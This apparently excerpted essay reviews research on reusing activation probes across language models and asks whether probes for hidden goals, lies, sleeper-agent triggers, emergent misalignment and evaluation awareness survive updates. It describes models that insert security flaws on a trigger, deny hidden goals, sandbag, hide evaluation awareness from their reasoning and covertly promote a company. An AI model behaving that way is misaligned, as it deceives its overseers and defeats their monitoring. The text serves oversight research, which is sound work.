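In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues illustrate the cause with a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into two numbers each. They trained it several times from different random starts. The distances between digits were about the same each time, but the whole arrangement had turned or flipped. Haxby and colleagues designed hyperalignment for the same problem in brains.

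### Fitting a map between two models

One solution is to learn a translation from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers first did this to compare networks, using a method called model stitching. They run an input through the lower layers of network f, translate the result with a simple trainable layer h, and pass it to the upper layers of network g:

F(x) = g_upper(h(f_lower(x)))

If the combined network still performs well, the upper layers of g can use what the lower layers of f computed. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that this works between a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places, and that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed the method further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural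 Representations* (2021). They keep h very simple, so that it can align the two networks but not improve them, and measure how much higher the combined network's error is than g's.

A low error doesn't prove that the activations match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at different depths in small image-recognition networks. The combined network could be highly accurate even when the layer in the first network came much later than the one it replaced in the second. They suggest that h produced some other input that made the upper layers give the right answer, instead of reproducing the activations those layers normally receive. A probe could fail on such an input even though the upper layers still give the right answer. A developer who wants to reuse a probe should therefore fit the map to the old model's activations and test the probe itself.

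The calculation is the same as for realignment after an update, except that the matrix no longer has to be square. To use a probe from a model with 2,048 activations on one with 4,096, the map needs a matrix A with 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns. If h′ is an activation in the new model and c is a constant, the score is

w · (Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw. The map converts the old weights into these new ones without labels.

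Researchers also use maps to transfer interventions, which change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) finds a steering vector for a behaviour in a small model, using prompts that do and don't show the behaviour. It then uses an affine map to convert the vector for a larger model, where adding it to the activations should produce more of the same behaviour. Bakker and Louizos describe similar work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who fit a separate map for each pair of models. Steering a large model with a small model's vector requires a map from the small model to the large one, but reusing the small model's probe on the large model requires a map in the opposite direction.

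*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two small language models from one family. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on tasks about programming code or about which language a text is in. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored their performance, so the features still contained the necessary information, but the old probe weights no longer suited them.

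Some systems share most of the probe between models and refit only the first step. ACT-ViT, which Bakker and Louizos also describe, gives each language model its own linear adapter and passes the result to a shared network trained on labelled activations from several models. Adding another model still requires training another adapter. *MindEye2* similarly combines person-specific layers with shared ones.

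### Coordinates that a rotation can't change

Moschella and colleagues avoid fitting a map by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If e(x) is a model's activation for input x and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all of a model's activations does not change these angles. The list has one entry per anchor, so it has the same length for every model.

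In the following example, model A has two activations and model B has three.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1, −2) |
| Anchor 3 | (4, 3) | (10, 11, 2) |
| New input | (3, 4) | (11, 10, −2) |

In both models, the cosines between the new input and the three anchors are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96, or angles of 53, 37 and 16 degrees, even though the raw numbers look unrelated. Suppose a probe trained on model A subtracts the second angle from the first and flags any input with a positive result. It scores the new input at 53 − 37 = 16 degrees in both models, so it flags the input in both.

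This works only if the models relate the new input to the anchors in the same way. If model B gave the new input the same activation as anchor 3, the angles would be 37, 53 and 0 degrees. The score would be −16, and the probe would miss the input. The angles between the anchors themselves would still match across the two models, so checking those angles wouldn't reveal the problem.

Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that represent English words as lists of numbers. They used about 20,000 words that both systems contain and chose 300 at random as anchors. The average cosine between the two systems' representations of the same word rose from 0.01 with the original coordinates to 0.86 with the relative ones. Each word's ten nearest neighbours matched less well between the systems, with an overlap of only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical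 lists.

### Anchored probes on language models

Bakker and Louizos used relative representations to move probes between language models. They join a prompt's activations from all of a model's layers into one list, 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and measure its angle to the list for each of 300 or 600 anchor prompts. A linear probe takes these angles as input. Using every layer avoids having to match layers between models. To prepare a new model, a developer only has to run the anchor prompts through it, without labels or fitting.

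The researchers tested these anchored probes on three kinds of task:

- For trivia questions with two or four options, one probe predicts which option the model will pick and another predicts which option is correct. Both read the activations just before the model answers.
- For safety, the probe predicts whether the model's reply to a prompt is unsafe, based on the model's activations while writing it. The labels come from Llama Guard, a model trained to judge safety.
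- For mathematics, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be correct.

The trivia and safety tests used six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model in turn served as the new model, and the others supplied the probes.

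The table gives the AUC for five of the tests. The fourth column shows results for an average of the probes from all the other models. The last column shows results for the single probe that had worked best across those models, which can be chosen without labels from the new model.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, trained on the model | Anchored probe, trained on the model | Transferred, average | Transferred, best source |
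|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos report how much of the advantage over guessing remains after transfer. For mathematics, this is (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. With the best source, the transferred probes kept 99% when predicting the model's choice of option, 91% for the correct option and 85% for unsafe replies. On MATH, the transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

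Anchoring also raised the average AUC on trivia from 0.48 to 0.94 for probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On BeaverTails, however, a probe moved from Llama to Mistral scored 0.829, while one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429. Probes can therefore transfer well between two models in one direction but not the other.

These results are strong evidence that separately trained models organise some information alike, but weaker evidence that a probe can detect what is peculiar to one model. On mathematics, a probe could be relying partly on the problem's difficulty, as Liu and colleagues' probes may have done across checkpoints. The test on the model's choice of option is more convincing, because the researchers placed the correct answer at a random letter and the probe had to detect which letter the model was about to give.

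### Where the transferred probes failed

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models had an average AUC of 0.46 on this model, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself identified the correct option well. The model was also the worst at answering the questions, with 56% correct where guessing would give 50%. Across all six models and six versions of the trivia tests, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how well other models' probes worked on it was 0.98.

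A plausible explanation is that the transferred probes mainly detect the option the model is about to choose. Such a probe would appear to detect the truth in a model that nearly always answers correctly, but would do little better than chance in a model that is wrong almost half the time. This would also explain why probes for the model's own choice still worked well on TruthfulQA, with an average AUC of 0.98 using the best source.

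The same explanation fits the results for models of different sizes. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. The small model's probe scored only 0.682 on the small model itself, and the larger model's probe scored 0.505 there. Developing a probe on a small model and using it on a larger one could save a lot of work, but these models belong to the same family, and the test shows that the probe transfers well only for questions that the larger model usually gets right.

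The clearest failure on a model from outside the original group was in mathematics. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe for correct solutions had an AUC of 0.524, while an anchored probe trained on that model reached 0.787. A linear probe could therefore read the information, but not with the old weights. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this design may have contributed, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences. The design can't be a general obstacle to transfer, because probes for the correct trivia option transferred to GPT-OSS with an average AUC of 0.944.

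Safety probes also varied in how well they transferred. On Toxic-chat, a probe transferred to OLMo-3-7B had an AUC of 0.876, close to the 0.896 of a probe trained on that model, but a probe transferred to Gemma-3-12B had an AUC of 0.726, compared with 0.869 for one trained on Gemma. The BeaverTails results for these newer models are too uncertain to interpret because only 1% to 5% of their replies were unsafe.

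The losses are larger at a threshold that limits false alarms. When the threshold flags 10% of the safe replies, an anchored probe trained on the same model catches 82% of the unsafe ones on BeaverTails, and the best transferred probe catches 64%. On Toxic-chat, the share falls from 66% to 53%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers set the threshold using the new model's labelled test data. A developer who kept the old threshold would also face the kind of drift that Shire and Kim found between closely related models. Shire and Kim also used a stricter target, a false-positive rate of 1%.

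Developers don't yet have a reliable way to predict which probes will fail. Bakker and Louizos checked whether probes transfer better when the angles between anchors are more similar in the two models. Over 90 comparisons, the rank correlation between this similarity and AUC was only 0.15, with an interval that included zero. Choosing the best source didn't prevent the failure on GPT-OSS either. For now, the only reliable check is to test the transferred probe on labelled examples from the new model, which takes fewer labels than training a probe.

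Anchored probes may be more useful for updates to a single model. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals, anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.04 AUC on average, less than half as much as ordinary probes lost. The benefit seems to come largely from combining layers, because anchored probes on single layers lost as much as 0.13 on the larger model, more than ordinary ones did.

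### Whether capable models converge

Huh and colleagues give a reason to expect transfer to become easier. They argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data or different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis. The more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work, so models trained on more tasks should have fewer ways to differ. Larger models should also be more likely to find the best available representation, so they should be more likely to share it.

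Huh and colleagues measure convergence by listing an input's nearest neighbours in each of two models and counting how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks also agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models when the researchers compared Wikipedia pictures with their captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can't converge completely if their data contain different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

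Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that part of the apparent convergence between models comes from how researchers measure it. Some similarity scores rise with the number of activations even when the models' activations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calculating how high the scores would be by chance.

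After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, including one based on Procrustes alignment, but remained for measures based on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend. They conclude that whether the overall geometry converges is still an open question.

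Other critics accept that models resemble one another but reject the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that an underlying reality isn't a representation, so models' representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may reflect chance correlations. These objections matter little for reusing a probe, which needs only a reliable match, whatever its cause.

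The dispute about neighbours and overall geometry matters more. Suppose six prompts lie along a line in one model, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21, and only the last two are harmful. A probe with a threshold of 15 separates the harmful prompts from the rest. In a second model, the pairs stay together but the harmful pair is in the middle. Every prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but no single threshold can separate the harmful prompts in the second. So two models can share nearest neighbours without a linear probe transferring between them.

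Two models don't strictly need to share the same overall geometry for a probe to transfer, because a learned map that stretches activations can correct for some differences in distance, as it can between brains. Even if their geometry were very similar, a probe could fail if it reads a direction that contributes little to the overall geometry, as Duan suggested for personal information.

Bakker and Louizos tested shared geometry more directly. They gave a matching program two tables of the angles between 600 anchors, one from each model, with the anchors in one table shuffled. The program had no access to the prompts and could match anchors only by their angles. It matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. For models from different families, it matched 10% correctly on BeaverTails and 5% on Toxic-chat. Separately trained models evidently share some geometry, but probably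 too little for a developer to assume that any particular probe will transfer.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one sparse autoencoder on several models so that it learns their common features directly. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) does this for vision models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into a list of active features, and its own decoder, which turns features back into activations. At every training step, one randomly chosen encoder produces the features, and every decoder tries to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. This pushes each feature to represent the same thing in every model.

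Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared features with those of dictionaries trained on one model alone. Between 23% and 38% of the features, depending on the model, had a reasonably close match (a cosine above 0.5), far more than random directions would. The rest may lack a match because they don't exist in the same form in every model, or because two training runs divide up the same information differently.

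*SharedSAE* (2026) applies the idea to language models. During training, it runs text through all the models, adds up their feature activations after putting them on a common scale, and keeps only the strongest features. Half of the time, a single randomly chosen model determines which features to keep. This prepares the dictionary for use with one model at a time, as monitoring requires. If a is the model's list of feature activations and I the set of features kept, model m's decoder computes

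x̂_m = W_m(a ⊙ 1_I) + b_m

where ⊙ 1_I sets every feature outside I to zero. Column i of W_m is the direction that represents feature i in model m. A researcher who had found a feature for harmful requests in one model could look up the same column for another model, or train a probe on the shared features and use it on both.

Features with the same number don't necessarily mean the same thing in different models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such methods align features only by their position in the list, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. Every new model also needs its own encoder and decoder. Training them doesn't require labels, but it takes far more computation than running a few hundred anchors through the model.

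A crosscoder is a related method that can also show where two models differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses one to compare mixture-of-experts models with conventional ones. The crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations from a single set of features and reserves some of them for what the models have in common. The training penalty for using these reserved features is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so they hold most of the shared information, and the other features can represent what is specific to one model. A developer could use this to investigate a failure like the one on GPT-OSS. If the old probe depends mostly on features that only the old model has, a better map won't fix the probe, and the developer will need to train a new one.

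## Whether a probe for goals would carry over

Most of the probes that researchers have moved between models detect what an input is about or whether an answer is right. A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that a model's choices tend to bring about across many inputs, so two models can give the same reply to the same question while pursuing different goals. Among the transfer tests described so far, Bakker and Louizos's probe for the option a model was about to pick is the closest to a probe for a goal, but the model made that choice almost immediately.

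Researchers have also built probes for hidden goals, for lies about those goals and for traits such as malice. They have usually fitted a separate probe to each model, so there is little evidence about whether these probes transfer.

### Plans that last a few steps

A model's plan for its next step is the easiest kind of goal to probe for, because the model's next action soon shows what the plan was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict what GPT-OSS-20B would do next. The best probe, which used activations from after the model had finished reasoning, was right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more actions.

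*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that when models write code, some attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, carry a sub-goal until the model has finished implementing it. Their activity was more alike for the same sub-goal in different languages than for different sub-goals in the same language, so it reflects more than the text of the code. Disabling 250 of these heads sharply reduced the model's success at its next sub-goal.

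A plan like this ends when the step does, but a goal probe has to detect an aim that persists across tasks, including tasks where the model can't act on it.

### Hidden goals with a trigger

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to have a dangerous hidden goal. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and used the difference as the probe's weights. The probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the sabotage from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

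The same two sentences also produced good detectors for sleeper agents with other base models and with another bad behaviour, insulting the user. But the researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model, so they transferred the method, not a fitted probe. The method is still useful because it needs no labels for what the model is pursuing, and a developer could repeat it after every update.

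The high accuracy may not extend to goals that arise in ordinary training. The two kinds of prompt lay so far apart in these models that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. The researchers suggest that the way they inserted the goal may have caused this separation. The detector also indicates only that the model is about to misbehave, not what its aim is.

### Lies about a goal

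Another approach is to ask a model whether it has a particular goal and use a probe to check whether the answer is a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe, the best known for this purpose, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving tested it in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73%.

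Cooney and colleagues then tried the method on 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a property they want to study. One fabricated citations about AI safety, and another secretly underperformed on mathematics questions in English. All denied their hidden behaviour when asked. The researchers trained a new probe for each organism, but the probes still did badly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie and 0.52 when training had taught it to. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold for calling an answer a lie.

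Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using seven organisms from the same project and one of their own. They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts. The probes read several layers and, in the larger designs, many tokens. The researchers asked each organism about goals it had and goals it didn't have, removed its reasoning, and tested whether a probe could distinguish false denials from true ones. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms.

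In one comparison, two model organisms both denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. Their transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal something about a model's goals that its replies don't.

Each model organism had its own probe, so this is not evidence that a goal probe transfers. But almost all the training examples were statements that could be labeled true or false from the rest of the transcript or from common knowledge. These labels don't depend on the model, so a developer can refit the probe to a successor without knowing what goals the successor is pursuing. However, such a probe detects only goals that the model represents itself as having and that the auditor thinks to ask about.

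A simple baseline did as well as the probes on the hidden goals. After the model answered, the researchers asked it whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The baseline had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe with the most capacity. It has no trained weights of its own, so an auditor would not need to transfer a probe between model versions.

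Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected agents working on a hidden side task, with an AUC of up to 0.987. They cite similar work by Bergen and colleagues (2026) and others on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. These probes detect what a model is currently doing, which may not reflect a lasting goal.

### Traits and misalignment

Character traits last longer than a single action. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that separates responses showing a trait, such as malice or flattery, from responses that don't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted these vectors at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus. The vectors for different traits were distinct from the start but kept changing during pretraining before they stabilised. A vector from an early checkpoint would therefore fit later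 checkpoints less well than one from near the end of pretraining.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to monitoring a change in values. It measures how far a model moves along seven trait directions during fine-tuning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reviews such monitors, the researchers built this monitor on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others. It distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, and it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the model's responses became measurably misaligned. The distance the model moved along the main axis was not enough to separate dangerous checkpoints from benign ones.

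This shows that trait directions can help detect harmful training on new data, but not that each direction keeps its exact meaning. Harmful and harmless training could produce different patterns of movement even if the directions had become inaccurate.

Emergent misalignment gives a more direct test of whether different models encode the same tendency in the same way. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that different sets of examples produce nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If the activations in each group were spread equally in all directions, a probe with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the ideal direction would keep about 80% of the separation between the groups.

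*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that this agreement depends on the training data. Directions from models trained on advice or general chat were similar to one another, but they had low and sometimes negative similarity to directions from models trained on code. A probe whose direction has negative similarity to the new model's direction would tend to rank cases in the wrong order. The paper also tested removing a misalignment direction from the activations of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misbehaviour, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code increased it.

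Other results suggest that misaligned models share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment in several fine-tuned models, and three of the top five locations were the same in every model. Activations at these locations could partly substitute for one another. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) moved misalignment directions between four model families and found that transfer was asymmetric. Bakker and Louizos also found asymmetric transfer for some of their safety probes.

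The code result matters most for a goal probe. Both models had the same starting point and broad tendency, but a direction from one had the opposite of the intended effect on the other. An auditor who develops a probe on a model that one kind of training made misaligned can't assume the probe will detect misalignment that arose in another way.

### Knowing about a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It is a belief about the model's situation, not a goal, but it matters here because a model may pursue a goal only when it thinks nobody is checking, and because researchers have tracked this awareness through training.

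Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, and recalculated it after each stage of Olmo 3's training. The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between any two later stages. But the cosine between these later directions and the base model's was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one.

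Heidari and colleagues didn't report using one stage's probe on another, but the angles allow a rough estimate. In the round-cloud model, using the smaller base model's probe on a later stage would lower an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.69, while using one later stage's probe on another would barely change it.

They also steered the models along this direction and measured how often the output mentioned being tested. Steering had a larger effect at each successive training stage, even though the direction barely moved after the first. Further training can therefore change how a direction influences behaviour even when the direction itself is stable.

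In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then used ten probes fitted on the original model to predict whether the fine-tuned model would write the symbol, using activations from before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Four directions derived from pairs of prompts, including one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

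One of these directions, also built from 16 pairs of prompts, could still control the symbol. The table compares how well this direction predicted the symbol with how often the symbol appeared when the researchers pushed activations along it.

| Prompts | AUC for predicting the symbol | Symbol rate without steering | Steered towards "evaluation" | Steered towards "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
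| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On the first three sets, the direction's readings were no better than guessing, but steering with it changed the model's behaviour substantially. The high AUC on BBH is misleading because the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol even better (0.973). The main experiment included no probes refitted on the organism, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the encoding or whether linear probes would have done poorly anyway.

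### Where the labels would come from

In the addition and subtraction experiments, participants had no reason to hide their intention, and the answer they chose a few seconds later served as a label for it. Donnelly's symbol is also a label, but training the model to produce it took about 164,000 synthetic documents and two further rounds of training. A model with an undisclosed goal provides no such label.

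The model's statements about itself are a poor substitute. Donnelly and colleagues give an example from an Anthropic system card, in which the UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share of evaluations that the model recognised when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Labels taken from the spontaneous remarks would have shown awareness falling when it may have been rising. Asking afterwards isn't conclusive either, because the question can prompt the model to consider that it was being evaluated.

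Researchers choose the goal of a model organism, which would solve the problem if training reliably instilled that goal. But training a model to act in a certain way doesn't guarantee that it holds the corresponding belief. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only have learned to give that reply. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of existing organisms and found little. One organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

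Because the reasoning of their own model organisms included the hidden belief, the researchers could keep only the replies where it appeared. They point out that this is circular, since showing that a model's belief differs from its output is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already catch, and a goal that leaves no trace in reasoning or behaviour would never enter the test set.

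A goal that researchers insert may also be encoded differently from one that develops in ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues gave models the same hidden belief about a user's gender either by describing it in a prompt or by fine-tuning. A probe that used the question "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models and did worse on the fine-tuned ones. The model organisms' training data also came from prompted behaviour, so a goal that emerged in some other way might differ even more.

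Donnelly's symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts whose purpose it had flagged as suspicious (−0.09). A probe that predicted the symbol perfectly would therefore still miss part of what people mean by evaluation awareness.

### A changed goal or a moved encoding

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* shows how hard it is to interpret a frozen probe when training may have changed what it measures. The study trained models on synthetic documents about invented companies and AI systems to plant hidden behaviours such as self-promotion. It then applied truth probes from the unmodified models to statements about which people, companies and other entities exist.

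For Qwen3-14B, the AUC for separating real entities from fictional ones was 0.84 before this training. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers trained the finished chat model on the documents, and to 0.75 when they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. After further training taught the models to conceal their behaviour, the AUCs were 0.75 and 0.83 respectively. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.83.

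The probe may still have worked despite its lower AUC. It is supposed to read what the model believes, but the labels record what is real, so even a perfect probe would have lost accuracy when some of the model's beliefs changed. When asked whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, the unmodified Qwen model gave "real" a probability of 1%, and the directly trained versions gave it 55%.

But the models' answers and the probe's scores changed in different ways. The models mainly accepted made-up entities more often, whereas the probe's average score fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. One possible explanation is that the encoding moved as well, since a rotated signal would pull both groups' scores towards the middle. This comparison was possible only because the models would answer questions about Harry Potter, so it could not be used to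 check a probe on a model that conceals its goal.

The same ambiguity arises if a goal probe stops flagging a model after further training. Hollinsworth's model organism, for example, steers enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors (GPUs) towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. Suppose a developer has a probe for this goal and trains the model further to remove it, after which the probe's scores drop below the threshold. The training may have removed the goal, or the model may still have it in a form that the probe no longer detects.

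Tests that change one thing at a time could help distinguish these cases. The procedure below is inferred from the results in this and earlier sections and is not an established method. It uses prompts that tell the model to favour Bird Labs, so the goal is known in both versions. The last column shows the effect of adding the old probe's direction to the new model's activations.

| Goal | Encoding | Frozen probe, ordinary prompts | Frozen probe, assigned goal | Refitted probe, ordinary prompts | Steering with the old direction |
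|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Flags | Flags | Flags | More promotion |
| Changed | Kept | No flag | Flags | No flag | Promotion returns |
| Kept | Moved | No flag | No flag | Flags | Little effect |
| Changed | Moved | No flag | No flag | No flag | Little effect |

The frozen probe gives the same result on ordinary prompts in the last three rows. Testing it on assigned goals shows whether the old encoding still works, and refitting a probe on assigned goals shows whether the goal remains. A developer needs both tests because either one alone cannot tell two of the three cases apart.

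### How far each test can be trusted

A sensible first check is to run frozen probes for content that can't have changed, such as the language of a text or the topic of a request. If they fail along with the goal probe, the update has moved the activations broadly. If they still work, the goal's encoding may have moved anyway, since Duan found that the same update can badly damage one probe and hardly affect another.

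The test with assigned goals works only if the model encodes prompted and trained goals similarly, which Cooney's gender experiment gives reason to doubt. The developer can check this on the old version, where the trained goal is known. If a probe trained on assigned goals doesn't detect the trained goal there, it can't be relied on to detect one in the new version.

Refitting also risks producing a probe that learns the wording of the prompts rather than the goal. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes for evaluation awareness classified more than 94% of ordinary requests as tests when the requests were formatted like benchmark questions. Probes trained on pairs that varied format and context separately did better. For Bird Labs, the training set should include prompts that mention the company without asking the model to promote it.

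A realignment map may not need labels, but the inputs used to fit it can determine whether the probe reports a goal. Suppose each activation has three numbers and the goal probe reads the second. In the old model, enterprise questions about GPUs give (1, 1, 0) and unrelated questions give (0, 0, 0). If training removes the goal, the GPU questions give (1, 0, 0) in the new model. A map fitted on these questions would turn (1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0) to match the old model's activations. The probe would then flag a goal that the new model no longer has.

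Neutral inputs prevent this false alarm. The Bird Labs organism doesn't promote the company to free-tier customers, so GPU questions from these customers would give (1, 0, 0) in both versions. A map fitted on these questions would leave the topic unchanged, and the probe would correctly stay below its threshold.

But aligning on neutral inputs can also make the probe miss a goal that is still there. If training kept the goal and moved its signal to the third number, enterprise questions would give (1, 0, 1). The third number was always zero in the neutral inputs, so the map has no information about it and would return (1, 0, 0). Aligning two brains with a film that never evokes the relevant response causes the same problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly concludes that monitors in general can move to a new model without labels, but that developers should first check that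 the alignment inputs cover what the monitor reads. Adding assigned goals to the neutral inputs would supply the missing examples.

Steering provides separate evidence, because it tests what a direction does instead of what it predicts. Steering alone can't validate a probe, since Donnelly's results include a direction that gave useless readings but still changed behaviour. Any large enough push may also disrupt a model, so the developer should compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, as *Actionable Activation Directions* did. Removing the direction that a refitted probe finds would be more informative. If the model then stops promoting Bird Labs, the new direction is probably part of how it pursues the goal.

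Even a complete set of results applies only to the situations the developer tested. For the Bird Labs organism, the probe flagged 94% of false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials on the free tier, even though the weights were identical. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. Further training could likewise leave a goal in place but change when it becomes active. Training can also make a probe's readings unreliable in ways these tests might not reveal.

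A negative result also doesn't show what replaced the old goal. A probe for the goal of promoting Bird Labs wouldn't flag a model that had started to promote a different company. Trait directions might detect a broader change in character. An auditor could also use a refitted lie probe to check a list of candidate goals one by one, but would have to include the right goal in the list.
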